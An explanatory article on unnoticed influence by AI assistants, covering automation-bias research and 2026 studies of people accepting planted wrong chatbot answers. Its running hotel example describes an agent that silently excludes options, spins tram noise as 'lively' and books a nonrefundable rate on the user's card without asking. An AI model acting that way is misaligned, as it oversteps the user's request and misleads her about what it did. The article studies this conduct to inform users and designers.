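# How Much AI Systems Shape Users' Decisions and Reading Without Their Noticing

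## How an assistant comes to make choices for its user

An AI assistant is a program that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. The best-known assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People ask assistants to look things up, summarize long documents, draft messages and give advice. People also hand whole tasks to agents, which are AI systems that work in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

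A request to an assistant nearly always leaves something open. A user might ask for a summary without saying which paragraphs to drop, or for a polite reply to a landlord without saying how polite it should be. The assistant has to settle these points to produce anything, and when it settles one without asking, it makes a choice on the user's behalf. Most such choices are trivial, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be useless. But some change what the user goes on to read, think or choose, and she may attribute the result to her own judgement or to the facts. Unnoticed influence is a change that the assistant caused but that the user does not attribute to it.

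### Booking a hotel

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the reviews and book her a quiet, reasonably priced room near the conference centre from Tuesday to Friday. A few minutes later, she has a confirmation from a hotel called the Station and four sentences on why the hotel suits her.

The agent opened two booking sites and read the reviews that each listed first. It did not open the hotels' own pages or the forum where people who attended last year compared notes. The search form required a number for "reasonably priced", so the agent entered a limit of €150 a night. That excluded the Garden, the quietest hotel in the district, even though the user's employer would have paid its €165 rate without objecting.

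An agent has narrowed its user's hotel search to two options. The Harbour costs €120 and is 25 minutes' walk from the venue; the Station costs €145 and is five minutes away. The ranking depends on how much a minute of walking is worth. At €1 a minute, the Harbour comes to €145 (120 + 25) and the Station to €150 (145 + 5), so the Harbour ranks higher. At €2 a minute, the totals are €170 and €155, so the Station ranks higher. The user never gave a figure, and the agent may never have written one down, but any ranking of these two hotels on price and distance implies one.

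The agent then wrote its summary. Thirty of the Station's 400 reviews complain about trams at night, and the agent could have reported those complaints, mentioned "some street noise" or left the matter out. It wrote "lively, central location", which presents the trams as an advantage. Finally, it booked the cheaper prepaid rate, although a refundable one cost only €15 more, and charged the card she had on file.

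A competent human travel agent might have made all the same choices. The only problem is that the request did not determine them. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) makes the same observation about data analysis. A scientific question rarely fixes a single way of answering it, so an agent has to decide what to measure, whom to include and which results to emphasise. The paper raises the concern that agents make selective analysis easier to carry out and harder to detect. Missing records are part of the difficulty. According to *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), delegation gives an agent discretion, but people rarely ask for the beliefs that guide its choices or include them in the record of the decision.

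### Four stages of a task

A scheme from before chatbots were common helps to sort these choices. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions of a system into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

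| Stage | What the agent settled | What the user sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Which sites to open, which reviews to read, the €150 limit in the search form | At most a few links |
| Analysing it | How serious the tram noise is, what the summary omits, how to word the rest | The finished summary |
| Selecting a decision | How to trade price against distance, which hotel comes first | The winner, perhaps with a runner-up |
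| Acting | Prepaid or refundable, which card, when to pay | The confirmation |

This classification isn't a perfect fit. If the agent had first collected every hotel and then removed the expensive ones, the price limit would belong under selection. The difference matters because the Garden would then have appeared in the agent's log. It doesn't appear there because the agent put the limit in the search form.

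Users see least of the gathering stage, where agents can favour some sources over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which covers 12 agent models, found that a source's identity itself affects what an agent selects, and that supplying missing information weakens this preference. An agent might favour a room partly because of the site that lists it. Some agents also keep a memory, a store of notes about the user, which can affect the sources they cite. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), naming a preferred publisher in memory raised its chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. The user may well have expressed such a preference herself, in a conversation months ago that she has forgotten.

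An assistant can automate each stage to a different degree. At the selection stage it can show ten hotels, three, or one. At the action stage it can wait for approval, or book and report afterwards. Many products put their safeguard at the end, with a question such as "Shall I book the Station for €145?" The user can then stop the booking and reject the selected hotel, but the question doesn't restore options the assistant has already dropped, such as the Garden.

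### Changing the outcome, noticing, objecting

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the assistant changed the outcome, whether the user noticed, and whether she would object if she knew. Answering one does little to answer the others.

The user might have booked the Station anyway after an evening of searching, in which case the agent made a dozen choices for her and only saved her time. Or she might have found the Garden and booked it, in which case the agent changed the outcome without her knowing. Whether she would mind depends on her circumstances. If she had a strict travel budget, she would be glad of the price limit. Influence can also be visible and welcome, as when she asks for a recommendation and takes it. She might also object to influence that didn't change the outcome. For example, if the agent favoured the Station because the agent's maker earns a commission there,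 she could reasonably be annoyed even though it was the best hotel for her.

Each question also needs different evidence. Finding out whether the assistant's choice changed the outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Noticing concerns what the user believes, so someone has to ask her, preferably before telling her what to look for. Whether she would object is hypothetical until someone shows her the hidden choice.

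Satisfaction ratings cannot stand in for any of this. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, personalising an agent to a participant's context changed what participants decided, while their evaluations of the agent hardly moved. They did report feeling more influenced. So they had noticed something, and a company that looked only at the ratings would have missed both the effect and the noticing. (Whether unnoticed influence wrongs the user is a philosophical question, and her objection would be evidence on it without settling it.)

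Users can fail to notice a choice in several ways. One is not realizing that there was a choice at all. The price limit is the clearest example. The user thinks she got the best hotel near the venue and doesn't realize that the limit had already excluded one nearby.

In another case, she knows she is making a choice but doesn't notice the agent's influence on it. Say the agent shows her both remaining hotels, describing the Harbour as "a bit out of the way" and the Station as "lively", and lets her pick. She takes the Station and explains that she wanted a short walk. That may be her only reason, but if the agent's wording also swayed her, she would be unlikely to mention it.

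A user can also notice the influence but misjudge its size. She may say the assistant gave her "a little push" when it decided the matter or had no effect. The error grows if she also misjudges the direction of the influence. A lean is an assistant's preference for one of several defensible options, and users guess at leans and correct for them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* points out that the prior belief a user expects an agent to hold may differ from the one it actually holds, which can mislead her about its conclusions. A traveller who assumes that her agent looks for bargains will take its praise of a more expensive room as strong evidence for that room. If the agent actually leans towards hotels beside stations, and the room is in one, its praise is much weaker evidence.

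These conditions need different remedies. If the assistant writes "I left out hotels above €150", the user learns about a choice she couldn't see, but the assistant's wording can still affect her decision. Even if she reflects honestly, she can't tell how much the assistant influenced her, because she experiences only one version of the booking.

### Measuring influence with the flip rate

A user booking the hotel her assistant recommended is weak evidence that the assistant influenced her. She had told it what she wanted, so its recommendation would often match her own choice even if she never read it. Comparing people who use assistants with people who do not is only slightly better, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who delegate a booking may care less about hotels. Asking people whether the assistant swayed them can only reveal influence they noticed.

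Random assignment avoids these problems. Suppose 200 people are choosing between two reasonable hotels, A and B, and the assistant favours A for 100 of them, picked at random, and B for the rest. Because the picks are unrelated to people's tastes, the two groups will on average contain the same mix of light sleepers, bargain hunters and people who hate walking. If the groups' bookings then differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant's lean caused the difference.

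Suppose 70 of the 100 choose A when the assistant favours A, and 40 of the 100 choose A when it favours B. The flip rate is the difference between the two shares:

flip rate = 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points

If nobody defies the assistant by choosing the opposite of what it favours, this means that out of every hundred people, 40 choose A whichever option it favours, 30 choose B regardless, and 30 go along with it. If some people defy it, more than 30 go along with it, because each person who defies it offsets one who follows it.

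All 70 people who chose A when the assistant favoured it can sincerely say "I would have picked it anyway". On the simple reading, this is true of 40 of them and false of the other 30, but nobody, including the experimenter, can tell which are which.

Published accounts often give an agreement rate instead, the share of people who chose whatever the assistant favoured. Here 70 agreed in one group and 60 in the other, which makes 65%. With groups of equal size the two measures convert directly:

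agreement rate = (100% + flip rate) ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 50% means a flip rate of zero, however popular one option is. If 90 of the 100 people in each group choose A regardless, 90 agree with the assistant in the group where it leans toward A and 10 agree in the group where it leans toward B, which averages to 50%. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, assigned leans at random in a 2026 experiment with professional analysts. A Romanian press report, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, gives the same baseline of about 50% for an agent without influence.

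A flip rate compares the effects of two opposite leans, so a further group without any assistant would be needed to show what people choose unaided. It is also imprecise when groups are small. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around those 30 points runs from roughly 17 to 43. The rate measures the effect of a lean once an assistant has one, but doesn't show whether assistants in ordinary use have it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary on the Anthropic experiment, points out that the researchers had set up their agents to push in one direction and that every option was defensible. It adds that following a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy.

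### Terms from research on automation

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from psychologists who studied people working alongside automatic systems. The tasks in those studies usually had a right answer, and the machine sometimes got it wrong.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its chance of error warrants. For example, a traveller whose assistant has made twenty correct bookings might stop opening the confirmations, even though a wrong date would cost her €435. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, based on experiments with people monitoring machines.

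Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, so that the machine's omissions and false advice go uncorrected. For example, when an agent reports that no quiet hotel exists under €150, a user might accept the report as if she had done the search herself. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, say that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice brings out complacency. In practice the two overlap, since a person who has stopped searching will also overlook what the machine leaves out, and the 2010 review proposes a single model to explain both.

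Over-reliance is accepting incorrect output from an AI system. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the word more broadly, for a misuse of automation that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The narrower sense is easier to measure because it requires only an incorrect output and a record of whether the person accepted it. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

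Cognitive engagement is the user's own work of forming a view, comparing options and checking before she accepts an output.

Complacency is about how much a person checks, automation bias is about what she uses as evidence, and over-reliance is about whether she accepted an error. They don't always occur together. Someone can be complacent for years and never over-rely, because the system happened to make no errors. Someone else can weigh a wrong answer carefully and still accept it because the arguments for it were good. Neither the Station nor the Harbour is a wrong answer, so a test of over-reliance would detect nothing there, even if the agent's lean toward one of them had decided every booking.

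## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Airlines, power stations and chemical plants automated much of their work decades before chatbots were common. They usually kept a person to watch the machine and step in if it failed. Psychologists found that these people often watched badly, and that they could get worse at it when the machine behaved consistently. Users have a similar job whenever an AI assistant gives them a finished summary or booking to check.

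### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that they can't work out how to automate. Operators are left mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

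Taking over from a machine requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that they need to be more skilled than average at that point, with a lighter workload than average.

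The operator's knowledge fades as well. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but someone who has to intervene within seconds doesn't have time to.

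The operator still has to watch the machine, but Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

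The last step in Bainbridge's argument is that even an operator who isn't bored and has forgotten nothing can't check the computer's decisions in real time. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it's unclear why it should settle which ones to accept. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

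Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some parts of her argument apply to AI assistants better than others. The half-hour limit applies to people watching dials, and few people use a chatbot that way. The impossible task is more relevant. A user usually asks for a summary of an 80-page report because she doesn't have time to read it, but reading it is the only full check on the summary. Without doing that, she can judge whether the summary sounds plausible, which is about as much as the plant operator can do.

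### A flight simulator with an unreliable monitor

Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people watch an automatic system while busy with other tasks. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for faults.

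*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory, describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 of the participants. The screen showed four gauges for temperature and pressure. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred at unpredictable moments, each shifting a pointer away from the centre of its gauge. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key.

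In the constant-reliability group, the routine was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, the routine switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had about the same number of faults left to find over the whole experiment.

The variable-reliability group detected more of the faults the automation missed than the constant-reliability group did. The difference was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was in every later one. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was detecting more than 80% of these faults, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes of working with the automation.

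For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the routine off, leaving all 16 faults in each block to the participant. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group, even though the automation had failed completely.

The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop revising it. A routine that behaves the same way every time gives them no reason to change that view. The researchers could also rule out some other explanations, because the two groups had detected faults equally well when they did the whole job by hand, and neither group was trading accuracy for speed.

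In another comparison in the 1993 paper, participants had no steering or fuel tasks and only had to monitor the gauges. They detected faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automated routine's reliability was constant or variable. So the faults were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks and the automation seemed to be handling the gauges.

The experiments are limited as evidence about real machines because a routine that misses one fault in eight would never be used in a cockpit. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also do harm at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but the researchers didn't test any routine that good. The report found no significant difference between participants whose routine caught 87.5% of faults and those whose routine caught 56.25%, but each group had only a handful of people, so the experiment could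 have missed a fairly large difference.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

In those experiments, the automation could only fail by staying silent. An aid that also gives instructions can fail by giving wrong ones. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with such an aid to people who flew without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment at greater length.

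Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could be wrong, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

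The aid did not flag six of the 100 events in the flights. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for participants who had never had an aid. Researchers call such a miss an omission error, because the person fails to respond to something the machine didn't report. The unaided group saw the same events on the same instruments, so the events weren't especially hard to spot.

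On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Participants made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. Only one person made none, and 23% made all six. There was no unaided group for comparison because people without the aid would have received no instructions from it. But all participants had accurate instruments in front of them and knew which source to believe when the two disagreed.

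Participants relied on the aid too heavily even though they underestimated its accuracy. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but participants guessed about 81% and 82%. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those figures come from only 39 people who answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

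Over all 100 events, the group with the aid did better than the group without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, according to the NASA report. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about six on the other 12. If both rates held steady, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it mishandled about one event in five.

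Whether that trade is good depends on which errors matter. A pilot who misses an engine fault may lose the aircraft, which is far more serious than a student losing a point for missing a map marker. An average score can also hide a change in where the errors come from. The aided students made fewer errors overall, but a large share of those errors came from the machine.

### Attention, and why experts aren't immune

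The simplest explanations, laziness and too much faith in machines, don't fit the evidence very well. The students in the NASA report trusted their aid less than it deserved, and the participants in the 1993 experiments did fine when they had only the gauges to watch.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains the failure to check machines mainly in terms of attention. When a machine has been handling one task reliably, people naturally shift their attention to their other tasks. Usually nothing bad happens, which gives them even less reason to check the machine. On this account, people make omission errors, missing a problem when the machine gave no warning, because they weren't looking. Inattention can also lead to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine, because they can act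 on it before checking anything else.

People can also look at the right information without taking it in. The operators Bainbridge described looked at the correct dial and wrote down its numbers without noticing them. A user who scrolls through an assistant's list of sources before accepting its answer may be doing much the same, even though a record of her clicks would suggest that she read carefully.

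The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and working in a team didn't protect people from it. These findings are easier to explain by a lack of attention than by a lack of skill. An expert knows better than a novice what a wrong reading looks like, but she has to look at the reading first, and a long run of good results gives her more reason than the novice has to look elsewhere.

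The review also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The evidence in the NASA report is a little more mixed. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

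Most of these measures made no detectable difference. Crews of two made as many errors as people flying alone, although the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the order to check had a measurable effect. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 with ordinary training, but it did not affect omissions.

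The attention account can explain that split. When an instruction appears on the screen, it can remind a trained person to compare it with the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so she has to remember to look without any cue. But 2.59 wrong instructions out of six is still a lot for people who had just heard a warning about exactly this mistake. (Later sections take up whether people treat wrong answers from chatbots the same way, and which remedies work better than warnings.)

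### How often a person should check

Checking a machine takes time and attention, so a sensible person will seldom check one that seldom fails, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating a missed fault as a sign that somebody wasn't paying enough attention, as the discussion so far has done. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the word in safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator has to show that she checked less often than the best strategy would have required.

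Suppose a traveller's assistant books her hotels. Opening a confirmation and comparing the dates takes €1 worth of her time, and a wrong date would cost her €435. If the assistant gets the date wrong once in 100 bookings, each unchecked booking costs her €4.35 on average, so she should check them all. If it gets the date wrong once in 1,000 bookings, an unchecked booking costs about 44 cents on average, so checking isn't worth the euro. The break-even point is one error in 435 bookings. Below that rate, her best policy is never to check. She will then miss every error, and a researcher who counted only her misses would mistake this policy for complacency.

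The same reasoning applies to the flight simulator. A fault that the automation missed stayed visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds would catch all of them, at a cost of 60 glances per block. Someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about a third, for 20 glances. Because the catches fall in step with the glances, looking every ten seconds is worth it whenever looking at all is. That depends on how many faults there are to find and on how many glances' worth of effort each one justifies:

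| Value of catching one fault | 2 faults left per block (87.5% reliable) | 7 faults left per block (56.25% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 glances | Worth 40, costs 60: don't look | Worth 140, costs 60: look every 10 seconds |
| 40 glances | Worth 80, costs 60: look every 10 seconds | Worth 280, costs 60: look every 10 seconds |

In the top left cell, a perfectly rational participant detects nothing. The researchers never told participants what a fault was worth. They said the gauges would be automated, so participants should focus on steering and fuel, but should still supervise the automation and respond to whatever it missed. Some of the neglect may have come from people following the instruction to focus on steering and fuel.

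I don't think the objection disposes of the 1993 result, though.

If watching the gauges had taken much attention away from the other tasks, the variable-reliability group's extra detections should have come with worse steering or fuel management. The 1992 report found no significant difference between the groups on either task. The extra glances seem to have taken little attention, which puts the participants closer to the bottom row of the table, where looking is worthwhile at both levels of reliability.

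*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes a more formal approach to finding the best strategy, and its results support the same conclusion. It assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that the model penalizes more than the way the others did. This is evidence of complacency in Moray and Inagaki's stricter sense, although it depends on the penalties the model assumes.

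Another difficulty with checking rarely is that the traveller has to know the error rate. An assistant that gets one booking in 20 wrong would still get 20 in a row right about 36% of the time, even though such a run feels like a good record. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 435, she would need about 1,300 checked bookings without an error. Published error rates could make this checking unnecessary if they covered bookings like hers. Otherwise she is likely to stop checking long before her own experience justifies it, and she will then no longer collect the evidence that could change her mind.

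### Doctors who lose the machine

The argument that rare checking is rational also depends on people still being able to check well when they decide to. Bainbridge doubted this because she expected skills to fade with disuse. A recent, much-discussed test comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, among other things. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as she works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres then performed some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived.

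Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the drop.

The study was observational, however, and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres over that winter could have contributed. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. The study counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture.

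Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, down from 28.4% of examinations before the tool was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that these tools raise detection. If the tool was helping here too, something other than lost skill was probably lowering detection rates after the tool was introduced, and it would have affected the examinations without AI as well.

Even if exposure to AI did cause the drop, disuse doesn't explain it well. These doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the tool, and three months is a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and searched less actively when the tool was off. Such a habit would fit the attention account better than Bainbridge's account of operators who lose skills through disuse, and it might be easier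 to reverse.

A study of experienced doctors can't address her other worry, about people who never acquire the skill. She wondered how much an operator would learn about a plant from a display designed so well that he could take it in without thinking. A trainee who has always had the suspicious spots marked for her is in a similar position. To measure the effect on their skills, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors and trainees to work with or without AI for months, then have all of them examine patients unaided.

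## How people handle wrong answers from chatbots

The students in Skitka's simulator had accurate gauges against which they could check the aid that misled them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has nothing similar to check the answer against, and the chatbot may sound just as sure when it is wrong. In 2026, two teams of researchers deliberately gave people wrong chatbot answers and counted how many they accepted. They could do this because their questions had correct answers, unlike a choice between two reasonable hotels.

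### Scoring reliance

When a question has a known answer, the AI system is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts its answer or rejects it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance is rejecting an answer that was correct. Two rates summarize the table:

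over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot the same 100 questions, and it gets 90 right. Ana accepts every answer, so she ends up with 90 correct answers, but her over-reliance rate is 100% because she accepted all ten wrong ones. Ben rejects six of the ten wrong answers, but also 12 of the 90 right ones, and substitutes his own guesses. His over-reliance rate is only 40%, and his under-reliance rate is 13%. Yet even if his guesses on the six wrong answers are all correct, he ends up with 84 correct answers, six fewer than Ana.

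Ben's scepticism would help if he had a more reliable source to consult. If the questions were about drug doses and he phoned a pharmacist whenever he rejected an answer, he would finish with 96 correct answers after 18 calls, 12 of them unnecessary. So a high over-reliance rate shows that someone isn't catching a tool's errors, but not that she is using it badly, because catching them may not be worth the effort.

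The over-reliance rate is also hard to measure with an accurate chatbot. If it gets one answer in 50 wrong, a participant who asks ten questions will probably see no errors, so researchers insert wrong answers deliberately.

### Puzzles with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a Czech news report on the research, includes an example: if five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long do 100 AIs need to write 100 programs? The correct answer is five minutes, because each AI takes five minutes to write one program, but the tempting answer is 100.

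In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short justification. Participants typed in their own final answers.

People given an AI assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

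Many of the 79.8% who accepted the assistant's wrong answer would have been wrong without it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and the assistant gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of on their own. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. The assistant could only affect the 52.8% of cases where people consulted it, so accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Out of every 100 people who saw a wrong answer, about 80 accepted it, but only about 27 of them would otherwise have been right.

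The term "surrender" also describes a mental process that the experiment didn't observe. Some participants may have worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting answer themselves and then found that the assistant agreed. The researchers would still have counted them as surrendering.

The random assignment still shows that the assistant had a large effect. With the correct answer as option A, the flip rate is 71.0% − 31.5%, or about 40 percentage points, even though participants often didn't consult the assistant.

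The later experiments varied the conditions. The second gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The rates below cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant:

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
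|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

Time pressure hardly changed how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. It did make them worse at solving the puzzles alone, so those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them after every puzzle whether they were right raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still accepted more than half.

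Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to accept them.

### Film questions and the option to abstain

The main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) was whether people would say they didn't know an answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

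The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model was likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. In the first experiment, participants could query it live, but about a tenth of the requests failed. For the other four experiments, they stored three of the model's answers to each question and showed one at random.

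In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The paper attributes the difference to "merely having access" to AI advice. But where the researchers counted requests and offered no payment, participants asked for advice on about nine out of ten questions, so they had nearly always read an answer before deciding whether to give one. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined fell just as much.

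The AI also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. In the three experiments where the researchers scored accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the answer changed from right to wrong for about 18 questions in every 100. The number of correct answers wouldn't have fallen if people had only used the AI to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped.

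That 9.2% is about what people would score if they copied nearly every answer. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, counted as correct. Another, that the *Beckham* uniform is white with dark blue trim, may also have counted, because the researchers would have accepted "white" alone. Someone who copied every answer would have got one or two of the 18 right, or between 6% and 11%.

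In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise alongside a fall in abstention from 44% to 3%, but the abstention figures come from a different experiment. In the third experiment, abstention fell from 17% to 1%. The researchers suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess.

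### Paying for correct answers

In the last three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only when a person has a better than even chance of being right. The fourth experiment reminded people of the rule at every question:

| Condition | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
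|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI, no payment | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI, payment | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

When money was at stake, people without the AI lost about three cents over the six questions, while people with the AI lost about 36 cents. Abstaining on every question would have cost them nothing.

Payment helped a little. When paid, people with the AI asked it for advice less often (on an average of 4.53 questions out of six, down from 5.27), abstained more and gave more correct answers. The researchers had predicted that payment would encourage abstention less when the AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment raised abstention only slightly, or not measurably, with or without the AI.

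Asking the AI less often can't be the whole reason for the improvement. In the last experiment everyone was shown the AI's advice, yet payment still raised accuracy among people with the AI from 7.2% to 14.3%. Some of them must have read the AI's answer and rejected it. The researchers didn't record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere, so those who rejected the AI's answer may have relied on memory or searched the web.

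### Borrowed confidence or a reasonable expectation

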